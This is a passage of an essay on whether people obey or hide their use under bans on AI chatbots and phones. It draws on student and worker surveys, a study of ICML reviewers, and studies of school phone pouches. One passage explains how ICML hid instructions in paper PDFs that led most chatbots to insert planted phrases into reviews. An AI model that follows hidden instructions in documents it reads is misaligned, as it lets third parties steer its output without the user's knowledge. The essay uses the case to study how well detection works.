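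Some students expect to break a ban on AI. Daniel Carvajal, Catalina Franco and Siri Isaksson, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (2024), asked students at the Norwegian School of Economics how they would respond to policies that allowed or forbade ChatGPT. Men more often said that they would keep using it under a ban, and the gap between men's and women's intended use widened. These answers were about an imagined rule, and people may be bolder in a questionnaire than in a course that counts toward their degree. But if AI helps with grades, a ban that nobody checks doesn't treat students equally, because it gives an advantage to those most willing to ignore it.

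One of the 20 students whom Mehreen and colleagues interviewed said students would not follow a complete ban, having seen classmates "getting away with it, and even getting better grades". Another recalled a course that banned AI but had no apparent consequences for using it. A third had used AI in a course that prohibited it, but never pasted in its text, and felt that the work "was still all my own". That student had replaced the instructor's rule with a personal one, much as Wikipedia readers did when they used its facts without citing it.

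The interviews also show that a rule can discourage honesty before anyone has broken it. One student chose not to ask an instructor for permission to use AI, partly because they feared being told no while everyone else kept using it. Students expected instructors to grade them more harshly if they admitted using AI. By contrast, a student whose instructor had encouraged AI use and asked only for proper attribution described attribution as a routine step.

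Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 instructors, several of whom doubted that they could enforce a ban. One said that the university discouraged detection software and called compliance "just sort of a trust situation". Another wasn't confident enough in detectors, which make mistakes, to rely on them, and had watched colleagues with complete bans spend a great deal of time on suspicions, meetings and reports. That instructor grades each piece of work on its quality and counts errors against it whether or not AI made them. Like the Middlebury clause, this approach penalizes errors such as the false claim about the Jesuits, but it doesn't address a good essay that the student didn't write.

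Mehreen and colleagues chose their students for variety, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. Du and He (2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students online for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*. Students who worried one SD more about being judged scored 0.38 SD higher on intention to hide their AI use, after allowing for the other factors in the model. The worry was stronger among students who thought AI use was risky (0.34) or frowned upon (0.29), and somewhat stronger among those unsure of the rules (0.18). Du and He recommend clearer policies, which would address uncertainty about the rules, the factor with the weakest link to worry of the three.

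Du and He surveyed students only once, so their results can't establish that fear leads to hiding, since students who already hide their use have more to be afraid of. The risks they asked about include academic penalties, which may push some students into hiding and persuade others to stop. Du and He measured only the hiding, but supporters of penalties care most about getting students to stop. Critics of bans can use the results to argue that penalties cut students off from help, which raises *k*, but the results provide little evidence about *c*.

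### Rules that somebody enforced

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI research, checked whether reviewers obeyed its rules on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Its organizers let reviewers choose between two policies. Policy A banned any use of LLMs, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Nobody who strongly preferred B was assigned A, so every reviewer under the ban had either asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

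*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers detected violations. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each submitted paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A human reader would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the form would submit a review containing both phrases. The chance of any particular pair being picked for a given paper was less than one in ten billion. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person checked every flagged review, and the organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

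The organizers found 795 offending reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors whose own submissions depended on their reviewing. The organizers rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the offending reviews and removed the 51 people who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews.

Both sides of the argument about bans can cite this case. The 506 reviewers who were caught had agreed to the rule, many had their own papers at stake, and the conference's *LLM Policy* had warned that violations could lead to rejection. They still broke the rule, and did so carelessly. The organizers acknowledged that the trick was easy to get round and had been public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who removed the hidden text or reworded the chatbot's answer would have escaped detection, so 506 is the minimum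 number of violators.

But that minimum is small. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those by people whom Policy B allowed to use LLMs. The share among Policy A reviews must be higher, though Agarwal and colleagues don't give it. If Policy A covered half of all reviews, it would be about 2%. Since the trap worked on most chatbots most of the time, wholesale pasting was probably rare among these reviewers, even though it would have saved them hours. No one knows how many asked a chatbot for a summary and then wrote their own review. Like Middlebury's footnotes, the planted phrases revealed forbidden use that showed in the text but missed less visible use.

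The severity of the penalty probably matters too. A student who cites Wikipedia at Middlebury risks a lower grade, while an author who omits a journal's AI statement seems to risk very little. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, now rejects papers without review if they make extensive use of LLMs and fail to disclose it. Comparing the number of declarations at ICLR before and after it introduced this penalty would help show whether penalties lead authors to disclose AI use or hide it more.

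Most of ICML's reviewers had chosen their rule, which students rarely do. The conference also built some random assignment into its two policies to compare their outcomes, and may publish the results. The results could show whether a ban makes reviews any better. None of the Wikipedia surveys examined whether bans improved students' essays.

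## Whether workers obey bans or hide their use: the internet, phones and AI at work

Employers can enforce rules in ways that professors can't. They own the office computers, can see what staff do on them, and can dismiss people who ignore a warning. Many jobs also produce something an employer can count, such as calls made or orders packed, so researchers can measure both whether workers obeyed a ban and whether it improved their work, as they have for the internet and phones. The evidence on AI bans at work comes almost entirely from workers' reports of their own behavior.

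### The internet and private phones

Office networks can block shopping and video sites, and Corgnet, Hernán-González and Schniter (2015) tested a similar ban in the laboratory. They had people work on a task and let only some of them browse the internet. Those with internet access got less done, unless their pay rose with their own output. A block is therefore most likely to help an employer who pays a fixed wage. Nobody in the laboratory could get round the block, so the result is an estimate of the effect of a ban that everyone obeys.

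Private phones are harder to control because the employer doesn't own them. In a survey of German managers, about five in six could not imagine banning private phones and enforcing the ban. Roughly a quarter of the firms already had a soft ban, and slightly more than half of the managers thought such bans didn't work. A ban might even do damage if workers take it as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found in a laboratory experiment that people put in less effort when the person in charge tightly restricted their choices.

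Researchers at Trier University in Germany tested a soft ban on phones in a real job. In early 2015 they hired 121 students to call people from a long list and persuade them to take part in a survey for a study of television habits. Each student worked alone behind a closed door for a single shift of about four hours, at a flat wage of €30. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Forty had no sign on the office wall. Forty-one had a sign that prohibited phones during working hours and said they caused distraction. The other 40 had the same sign with an added sentence: "We have a great deal of trust in you as an employee!" Nobody checked whether the students obeyed, and the students weren't told about the experiment until days later.

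Students without a sign dialed 1.43 numbers per minute. Those with the plain sign dialed 1.55 (8% more), and those with the trusting sign dialed 1.62 (13% more). Students with either sign also took fewer breaks, averaging less than one per shift, compared with 1.45 for students without a sign.

The signs had this effect even though most students disobeyed them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 17 of the 36 respondents without a sign (47%) said they had used their phones at least twice during the shift, compared with 16 of the 72 with a sign (22%). Another 25 respondents with a sign said they had used their phones once, so 41 of the 72 (57%) broke the rule. The researchers suspected that students felt safe breaking it once but not more often. For repeated use, the break-even ratio is 47/22, a little over 2.

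The ban had less effect on completed interviews, which were what the study needed. Students without a sign completed 4.15 on average, those with the plain sign 3.83 and those with the trusting sign 4.70. Neither sign made a statistically significant difference, but with about 40 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real one. A phone ban may also help with dialing, which takes only effort, but do little for persuading strangers, which takes skill.

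The students didn't seem to resent the ban. All three groups rated how much the employer trusted them at an average of 5.7 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale. The friendlier sign may have backfired slightly. Fourteen students who saw it did something careless, such as leaving out an area code or taking a pen, compared with five who saw the plain sign and six who saw none. These numbers are small, and the researchers were cautious about them.

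Permanent employees find out within weeks whether anyone checks for phone use, unlike students working a single shift. To test whether an unmonitored ban might still matter in a longer job, the researchers asked about 400 students at the University of Vechta in 2019 to judge phone use in an imaginary workplace. Each student earned €5 for choosing the most common answer, which rewarded them for reporting the general view instead of their own. The ban moved the average from 0.06 to 0.18 on a scale from −1 (very appropriate) to 1 (very inappropriate), and from 0.04 to 0.25 when the students imagined a long-term job. So a ban can make phone use seem less acceptable even where everyone knows that nobody is watching. However, the change was modest, and the students were judging an imaginary office.

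*Personal use of smartphones in the workplace and work–life conflict* (2023) examined a company that had completely banned the private use of smartphones at work and then allowed it. Conflict between work and home life fell after the change, apparently because employees felt less stress, and their performance didn't change. In the break-even formula, the benefit *b* that the ban had taken away was presumably the ability to deal with a family problem during the day. The performance result comes from one company and from an analysis that the researchers added later. It doesn't contradict the Trier result, because staff with other work to do may use their phones at sensible moments, and a student dialing numbers for four hours has few such moments.

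### What Danish workers did under AI bans

A chatbot can do part of the job, so workers have more reason to break a ban on chatbots than a ban on phones. The best evidence on whether they break such bans comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have surveyed workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including software development, teaching, law and accounting. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) reports that in the first round, in the winter of 2023–24, workers expected ChatGPT to make them much more productive, but employers' restrictions often kept them from using it.

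By the second round, in late 2024, bans had become rare. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed it, and 6% said it did not allow it. Another 13% said there was no policy, and 18% didn't know.

Most surveys of AI at work have much weaker samples than a Danish one, for which Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 22% completed the questionnaire. The researchers randomly varied the size of the prize in a lottery for everyone who finished it. Larger prizes attracted more people, but their answers were much the same, which suggests that the people who didn't respond would not have changed the results much.

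Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers under a ban were about one-third as likely as other workers to have used a chatbot for work, after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience. About 60% of all respondents had used one, so the figure under a ban must be near 20%. A ban is therefore associated with about 20 hidden users per 100 workers, instead of 60 open ones. The break-even ratio is 3, so the ban reduces total harm as long as a hidden user does less than three times as much harm as an open one.

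Some workers under a ban will have denied using a chatbot. If only half of the hidden users admitted it, the true number is 40 and the ratio falls to 1.5. That assumption is harsh but not absurd. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. Some of that gap may come from people exaggerating others' use. A Danish worker also has less reason to lie on a confidential questionnaire from the statistics office than to a manager.

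The result depends as much on the baseline as on whether workers answered honestly. The 60% figure includes workers whose employers encourage chatbots, 83% of whom had used one. An employer that drops a ban may only tolerate chatbots, so a fairer comparison is with workplaces that neither ban nor promote them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), a revision of the same study, reports 41% use where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them nor offered training. Against that baseline the ratio is about 2. If half of the workers who used chatbots despite a ban denied it in the survey, the ratio would be about 1, meaning that bans had hardly reduced use. The 41% is slightly too low as a baseline, because some workers in that group were under a ban.

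Other problems push the estimate in the opposite direction. The figures count anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, even a few times. A lawyer who tried ChatGPT twice in early 2023, before the firm banned it, and has obeyed the rule ever since would still count as a user under a ban. If the question had covered only the past month, *c* would probably be smaller and the ratio higher.

These ratios measure the effect of bans only if the bans caused the difference in use, which the survey can't establish because employers chose their own policies. Bans survived mostly in jobs with sensitive data, such as financial advice, or a strong need for accuracy, such as law. Comparing workers within an occupation removes only part of this problem, because a law firm with unusually secretive clients may both ban chatbots and employ lawyers who would have been wary of them anyway. Workers who like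 AI may also avoid or leave employers that forbid it. The survey also relied on workers to report their employer's policy, and someone who uses a chatbot every day has little reason to find out what it is. If some rule-breakers answered "don't know", the survey would overstate compliance with bans.

There is some evidence that firms with bans are similar to other firms. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership together explained less than 1% of the variation in bans within occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard still call their comparisons of employer policies descriptive. Existing differences between the two groups would have to be large to explain a threefold gap in use, so the bans probably did reduce use, though by less than the two-thirds that a simple comparison suggests.

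Women were less likely than men to use chatbots at work. Far fewer people used them in workplaces with a ban, but about 80% of the gender gap remained. The workers who kept using them despite a ban were therefore disproportionately men, as we would expect from the Norwegian students' answers about a hypothetical ban.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much workers lose by obeying a ban. On average, users said chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, the figure was 3.3% for legal professionals and 2.2% for financial advisors, or about 80 and 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. Users' earnings and recorded hours had not changed measurably. So in the occupations where bans were most common, *b* was real but modest in 2024. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so workers who obey a ban now probably lose more.

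### Why other surveys find more disobedience

Companies that sell workplace software or training publish much higher figures. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling technical incidents, commissioned a survey of 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States in April 2026. It found that 66% had used AI at work while believing that company policy didn't permit it (Janke, 2026, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*). Section, which offers AI training, reports in *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company* that 43% of knowledge workers at companies with a ban use AI regularly, and concludes, "Banning it doesn't work". Both figures could be accurate for the workers surveyed, but neither is the share of workers who ignore a ban.

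People often repeat percentages like these without saying what group they describe. In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) correctly reports that 78% of these AI users brought their own tools, which is about 59% of all knowledge workers. Xia and colleagues did careful interviews, but they wrongly cite the survey as showing that around 78% of all 31,000 people did so. Janke's post is inconsistent about its main result, giving the 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. None of these figures, nor any other figure for shadow AI, measures disobedience.

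The wording of a survey question can inflate the reported share of workers who break a ban, even when it is clear which workers the percentage covers. A worker who broke the rule once, two years ago, can truthfully say that they have used AI against company policy. In the Trier experiment, 57% of the students who saw a sign broke the phone ban. That figure alone could have made the ban look like a failure, although it roughly halved repeated use.

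Section's survey has a similar problem, because it counts people who used AI less than weekly as regular users. It found that 43% of employees used AI regularly despite a ban. About 6% used it daily, another 17% at least once a week, and the remaining 20%, nearly half of these users, less than weekly. At companies with no policy, 64% of employees used AI, and at least 33% of employees used it weekly. Use under a ban was therefore about a third lower by either measure, and the break-even ratio was about 1.5. Many workers ignored the bans, and these figures are close to the pessimistic reading of the Danish ones.

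"Company policy" also covers much more than bans. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarizes a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies. That could mean pasting a client's file into a chatbot the employer approves, or using ChatGPT at a company that has approved only Microsoft's Copilot. This shows that many people are careless about rules on AI, but it is very little evidence of what happens when an employer bans AI altogether. In the Danish survey, only 6% of workers said they were under such a ban, so at most 6% could have been breaking one.

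Many workers are also unsure what the rules are. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) found that half of Danish employees had no clear expectations from their employer about how to use AI, although almost half had employer-supplied AI tools. In Janke's survey, 29% of those who used AI for work were unsure whether they were allowed to. A worker who guesses that something is forbidden and does it anyway may not have broken any rule.

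Finally, the samples differ. PagerDuty's survey covered only companies with revenue of at least $500 million and left out IT staff, and Janke's post doesn't say how the polling firm found its respondents. One of the survey's other results raises doubts about how seriously people took the questions. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. If two-thirds of office workers had broken the policy, almost a third of all office workers at these companies would have faced formal consequences over AI, which is hard to believe. Perhaps some respondents counted any reminder about the policy as a consequence, or ticked whatever seemed to fit.

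The Danish study is therefore the best guide to *c*, though its data are two years old. Section's figures fall at the bottom of the plausible range, and PagerDuty's are hard to place on the scale.

### Hiding without a ban

Interviews suggest that many workers hide their AI use even without a ban, whereas the break-even formula assumes that people use AI openly until it is banned. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers between December 2024 and January 2025, excluding anyone whose employer prohibited AI. One worker said that older colleagues looked down on generative AI, so it was best not to mention it. Another didn't want to admit to daily use while the company's rules were still in draft. A lecturer used the guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to keep telltale words, such as "delves" and "underscores", out of his own writing.

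Some workers hid their use for reasons other than fear. One used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formulas and didn't tell her, because "She thought I was a genius". Others took pride in editing a chatbot's draft until no trace of AI was left, which they saw as proof of their expertise. A worker who does that is also checking the draft, so hidden use can be more careful than open use. This matters for *k* because, if people conceal their use even when it's allowed, a ban adds less secrecy than its critics assume, and lifting it removes less.

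Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. This group had an unusually strong reason to break a ban, because they used AI to describe diagrams, search cluttered logs and avoid asking sighted colleagues for help. Eight worked at companies that banned generative AI, and five of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop and kept it off company devices. If all eight would have used AI without a ban, the break-even ratio is 8/5, or 1.6. Eight people are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. But even in this group, three of the eight did not admit to breaking the rule. Another participant, whose employer had since approved some models, recalled that "it was a challenge resisting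 the urge to use them", which implies that they resisted at least some of the time.

One participant, to whom other employees occasionally report, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use and expected to continue as long as the work was good. Where managers do this, a formal ban works as a soft ban. Other participants, including some whose employers allowed AI, said they wouldn't work for a company that didn't use it. If many workers feel that way, companies with bans will gradually be left with staff who had little interest in AI, and surveys like the Danish one will overstate the effect of bans.

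### What hiding costs

Critics of workplace bans worry most about data, arguing that a worker who can't use the company's chatbot will paste the same confidential document into a free one. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work, predicts that staff under a ban will turn to unvetted alternatives such as Google's Gemini. The prediction is reasonable, but the study didn't measure it. It did find that employees generally knew little about what happens to the data they enter, and that company policies improved their knowledge somewhat. An employer that bans AI and says nothing more about it misses a chance to teach them this.

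Workers who use AI openly leak data too, as happened at Samsung before its ban. *k* depends on how much more a hidden user leaks than an open one, and the available figures don't isolate that. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, as *Detecting Shadow AI* summarizes it, found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with high levels of shadow AI. But those organizations may have been lax about security in general.

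PagerDuty's survey contains a hint that breaking AI rules and leaking data don't always go together. In companies with at least 1,500 employees, 72% of AI users said they had used AI against policy, compared with 66% overall. Yet only 27% of workers at these companies had entered customer data into a public AI tool, compared with 40% at smaller ones. Larger companies may have stricter rules, which more people break, but also staff who know not to paste in customer details. Given the doubts about this survey, the pattern is only suggestive, but one would expect the opposite if covert use were the main cause of leaks.

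Section found that workers who used AI at companies that banned it or had no policy were somewhat less skilled. They averaged the 44th percentile on knowledge of AI and the 26th on writing instructions for chatbots, compared with the 52nd and 34th for users at companies that approved of it. Only 23% of them used a paid tool, and free tools often have weaker privacy protection. These are real disadvantages, but gaps of eight percentile points don't suggest that a hidden user does three times as much harm. Approving companies may also have hired people who were already better at using AI.

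People who hide their methods also can't teach them to anyone. One software engineer whom Xia and colleagues interviewed learned at a weekly team meeting that Copilot could run tests on his code, which hadn't occurred to him. The colleague with the broken spreadsheet learned nothing, and would presumably need help with the next one. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The blind programmers in Cha and colleagues' study often needed a sighted colleague to tell them whether a chatbot had described a diagram correctly, and someone breaking a ban can't easily ask for that help. For these programmers, both *k* and *b* are probably well above average. Cha and colleagues want employers to treat AI as a possible accommodation for a disability instead of applying one rule to everyone. The approved alternative also has to work for the people who need it. One participant couldn't use the version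 of ChatGPT his company had built because it was inaccessible.

Employers could measure most AI use at work better than surveys can. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents an open detector for unapproved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on company computers. A company that ran a similar tool for a few months before and after announcing a ban could see how much use stopped without relying on workers to be honest, though the tool would miss use on personal laptops.

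## Whether less use means less harm: phones and web filters in schools

The signs in the Trier experiment roughly halved repeated phone use, but the students who saw them didn't complete reliably more interviews. Schools now face the same puzzle on a much larger scale. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) reports that at least 40 American states restrict phones during the school day. Legislators hoped these rules would help students concentrate. Schools record test scores, absences and suspensions every year, so researchers can check whether any of these improved where phone use fell. Nobody can do that yet for AI, so phone bans are the best available test of whether cutting the use of a technology also cuts the harm people blame on it.

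### What locked pouches did

The strictest common phone rule is an access ban, under which students lock their phones in a fabric pouch when they arrive at school, carry it all day, and unlock it on a magnetic base when they leave. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, obtained records from Yondr, the leading supplier, on 4,607 public schools that had bought its pouches. They combined these with test scores, attendance, discipline records, student surveys and location signals from phones.

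Schools that adopted pouches were about twice as likely as other schools to be in a city (58% against 27%), had twice the share of Black students (30% against 15%), and had much lower test scores in 2018. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave more weight to non-adopting schools that resembled the adopters in size, racial makeup, neighborhood income and location. After this weighting, the two groups had nearly the same 2018 scores, even though the weights weren't based on scores. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare 1,777 middle and high schools that adopted pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with about 40,000 that had not.

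They also pre-registered the study, publishing their methods and the outcomes they would measure before estimating any effects. A team that can choose among dozens of outcomes afterwards will nearly always find one that changed.

Teachers at schools that adopted pouches estimated that the share of students using phones for personal reasons in class fell from 61% to 13%, though they gave the first figure from memory. Teachers at other schools also reported a fall, of 25 percentage points, probably because many of those schools had brought in milder rules. So the pouches themselves account for a fall closer to 23 points than the full 48.

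Location signals, which phones send mostly when someone is using an app, fell by about 30% on campus by the third year. Students' phone use probably fell by more, because the signals also come from teachers' and visitors' phones, and a phone left on inside a pouch may still send some. But ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) mentions teenagers who get round the pouches by locking up a spare phone or a phone-shaped rock.

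Even so, the break-even ratios suggest that pouches reduced the harm from phones in class. The teachers' estimates give a ratio of 61/13, or 4.7. If the adopting schools would have seen the same 25-point fall without pouches, the ratio is 36/13, or about 2.8. A student who sneaks a look at a phone is unlikely to do nearly three times as much harm as one who uses it openly, and may do less, because a hidden phone is hard to use for long.

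Test scores barely changed, with an average effect of −0.002 SD. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 SD, which would move a middle-ranked pupil past about 3 in every 1,000 classmates. High school math scores rose by about 0.024 SD, enough to pass about 1 classmate in 100, while middle school scores fell by about half as much. The team revised the paper in September 2026, and Barshay still lists its academic result as near zero.

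Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, then fell back. Attendance didn't improve, and neither did students' sense of how likely schoolmates were to bully them online. Teachers benefited most clearly. The share who were satisfied with their school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75%, twice the increase at other schools.

Students' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year, and by the third it was 0.16 SD above its starting level. This is weak evidence that students adjusted over time, because the fall and the rise came from different schools. The fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2024–25, which had only one year of data. The rise came from schools that adopted them in 2022–23, where well-being had hardly changed in the first year. Well-being may also rise at the later schools, or the early ones may have been unusually willing or well prepared. There are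 also far fewer data on well-being, with about 3,400 yearly observations of schools against more than 200,000 for test scores.

A spokeswoman for Yondr told Education Week that the pouches had done "precisely what we've designed it to do", which was to limit access to phones. That is a fair reading of the evidence. But parents on average also expected pouches to improve test scores, friendships and, most of all, mental health, according to a Gallup survey that Allcott and colleagues helped to run. Students expected less and mostly opposed pouches.

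### Why so little learning followed

Incomplete compliance can't explain much of this. Allcott and colleagues estimate the effect of a perfect ban by assuming that learning rises in proportion to the phone use removed. If pouches removed 80% of use, as the teachers' reports suggest, a perfect ban would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD. If pouches removed only 20%, it would raise them by at most 0.04 SD.

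Teachers reported that about 62% of the schools that bought pouches had previously told students to keep their phones out of sight, and only 23% had had no formal policy. Many of the comparison schools had similar rules. The study therefore measures how much a locked pouch adds to such a rule, not what schools would lose by having no rule. This probably explains some of the disappointing results. But most students were still using their phones in class under the old rules, so the pouches could have made a large difference.

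A more likely reason is that students switched to other devices. They still had laptops and tablets, on which they could play games, text and open social media. David Figlio, who led a study of phones in Florida schools, said in FutureEd's *What the Latest Research on School Cellphone Bans Reveals* that students often do this. If a student watches ten minutes of videos on a Chromebook instead of a phone, phone use falls but learning doesn't improve.

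In *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*, a review for the National Education Policy Center, Prinstein and Evans (2026) found no published study of a phone rule that also limited entertainment on the school's own devices. Schools could investigate this fairly easily, because many already log what students open on school laptops. A rise in visits to gaming sites in the month after a school introduced phone pouches would be strong evidence that students had switched from phones to laptops for entertainment.

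Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger students, who have less self-control, may replace the phone with chatter or mischief, which would fit the rise in suspensions and the small drop in middle school scores. Phones were also a smaller problem in middle schools to begin with. In a survey they cite, 33% of middle school teachers called phone distraction a major problem, against 72% of high school teachers. The location signals fell less in middle schools too, so those schools may have had the burden of enforcing a new rule for less benefit. The researchers call these explanations speculative. The student surveys found no improvement in attention, which fits the explanations, but attention in the two groups of schools was already drifting apart before the pouches came.

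The greater harm may also happen after school. Figlio pointed out that phones could be damaging achievement through late nights and rushed homework, which no rule about the school day would stop. An English study, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*, compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 schools that banned recreational phone use and 10 that allowed it. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school, but their total use across weekdays and weekends was no lower. Average well-being was practically the same in both groups. The researchers surveyed each school once, so they had no data from before the rules, but the pattern suggests that pupils made up the lost time in the evening.

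The break-even ratio shows whether a ban reduces the harm of using a tool, but not how large that harm was. If the average student lost very little learning to a phone in class, perhaps because most of the scrolling happened during idle parts of lessons, a ban could remove nearly all of the scrolling and leave scores about the same. This is a reason to measure the harm of ordinary AI use before a ban, because we can't infer that harm from a high rate of compliance afterwards.

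### Whether a hundredth of a standard deviation matters

*Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, November 2026), a second national study, reached a more positive conclusion from similar numbers. It followed 3.3 million individual students at 4,600 schools over five school years, all of whom took the MAP Growth test in the fall and spring. Where schools introduced locked pouches, students learned about 0.01 SD more per year in math and reading than similar students elsewhere. Barshay gives the combined figure as 0.0087 SD.

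Phone use fell less than in the first study. Signals from phones on campus dropped by about 20%, and staff reported that the share of students misusing phones in class fell by 28 percentage points. Students with low scores gained no more than others. But at every level of starting score, fewer students had very large losses in reading over the year, which may mean that pouches help the few students whom a phone can distract for months.

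Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the study, defended the small gain by comparing prices. He told Barshay that pouches cost about $25 each, while tutoring raises scores much more but costs thousands of dollars per student. His argument has merit, because if $25 buys 0.01 SD, then at the same rate $1,000 would buy 0.4 SD, an extraordinary result for tutoring. But the $25 doesn't include the staff time needed to enforce the rule, or the lessons that students miss when a school suspends them.

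His other argument is that gains of 0.01 SD a year add up, and here the two studies do conflict. Students who learned an extra 0.01 SD each year and kept all of it would be 0.03 SD ahead after three years. Allcott and colleagues observed some schools for that long and found no such rise. Their estimates drifted slightly below zero after the first year, though by little enough to be chance. Both studies could be right if students lose part of the extra learning over the summer, which a test of progress from fall to spring would miss. The two teams also used different tests, and Burland and colleagues admit that too few schools have had bans for long enough to show whether the effect grows. Thomas Dee, a Stanford economist who worked on the first study, told the Associated Press that he hoped the Harvard team was right but wasn't "comfortable making that extrapolation".

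A statement from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, goes further. According to its headline, phone use in school may account for half of the decline in American scores since 2013. This is based on scores having fallen by 0.01 to 0.02 SD a year and pouches adding back about 0.01. The similarity between those numbers doesn't establish a cause. A tutoring program might also add 0.01 SD a year, but that wouldn't show that scores fell because schools had stopped tutoring.

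The center also looked at the state laws that took effect in 2025–26. Reading scores grew faster in states that banned phones all day, and math scores grew faster in states that banned them during lessons, by 0.015 to 0.019 SD. But scores in these states were already following a different trend from those in other states before the laws took effect, and the researchers were rightly cautious about both results.

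### Florida: suspensions first, gains later

Florida adopted the first statewide phone restriction in 2023. Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied one of the state's largest districts, which went beyond the law and required students to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day. The phone stayed within reach, so this was a conduct ban, but staff who saw a phone confiscated it until the final bell, and the student could face suspension.

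*Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?*, in Education Next, reports that phone activity in Florida high schools fell from 46 daily visits per 100 students to 10. In middle schools it fell from 62 to 31, and to 24 a year later. These falls are much larger than the 20% or 30% at schools with pouches, but that doesn't mean a threat of punishment works better than a lock, because the Florida figures are before-and-after counts without a comparison group. They also exclude staff phones by subtracting the activity on days when only teachers came in. The figures do show that a conduct ban can change behavior sharply when somebody enforces it.

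The ban applied to the whole district, so no schools were left without it for comparison. Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools with the most phone activity before the ban to the third with the least, reasoning that a ban would change more where students used phones more. The comparison probably understates the full effect, since the schools with the least phone activity were under the ban too.

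Scores didn't improve in the first year of the ban. In the second, scores on the spring tests rose by 1.1 percentiles more in the high-use schools, or about 0.03 SD. The whole district's scores had risen by between three and four percentiles since the spring before the ban, so crediting the ban with the entire rise would overstate its measured effect about threefold. Boys gained 1.4 percentiles, while girls and elementary pupils had no significant gain. Unexcused absences fell by 5 to 10%, and NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* (2025) reports that better attendance could account for as much as half of the improvement in scores. Less distraction in lessons wouldn't obviously explain better attendance. Perhaps school became more pleasant, or parents and students took the rules more seriously.

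In the first month of enforcement, suspensions were 25% higher than a year earlier, and they stayed high until the summer. At the schools with the most phone use, in-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%, while those of white and Hispanic students didn't change significantly. This gap closed in the second year. Black students' scores rose slightly less than white students' did, by 1.2 percentiles against 1.4, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The unequal suspensions are more serious, and they complicate Friedler and Turner Lee's argument that phone bans protect poorer children, because a rule that protects a group of students on average can still lead to many of them being punished.

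Schools can enforce a phone rule without suspending students. Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* describes Dothan Preparatory Academy, a middle school in Alabama that had students leave their phones in a lockbox. If a student broke the rule, the school kept the phone until a parent came for it, which could take days. Charles Longshore, then the assistant principal, said that there were far fewer fights and that he referred 20 students to summer school instead of about 80. The school's state test scores didn't change significantly. This is one school with no comparison group, and it may have changed other things when it adopted the rule. The national pouch study also found flat scores, but suspensions there rose in the first year. Dothan may have avoided such a rise because it didn't suspend students for breaking the phone rule.

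### Why studies in other countries disagree

The earlier studies that Allcott and colleagues surveyed had conflicting results. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found in 2016 that phone bans in England had raised exam scores, mostly among weaker pupils. Researchers in Sweden looked for the same effect in 2020 and found none. Bans in Norwegian middle schools improved girls' grades, cut their visits for mental health care and reduced bullying. A ban across Rio de Janeiro's school district improved test scores, while restrictions in individual Chilean classrooms did not.

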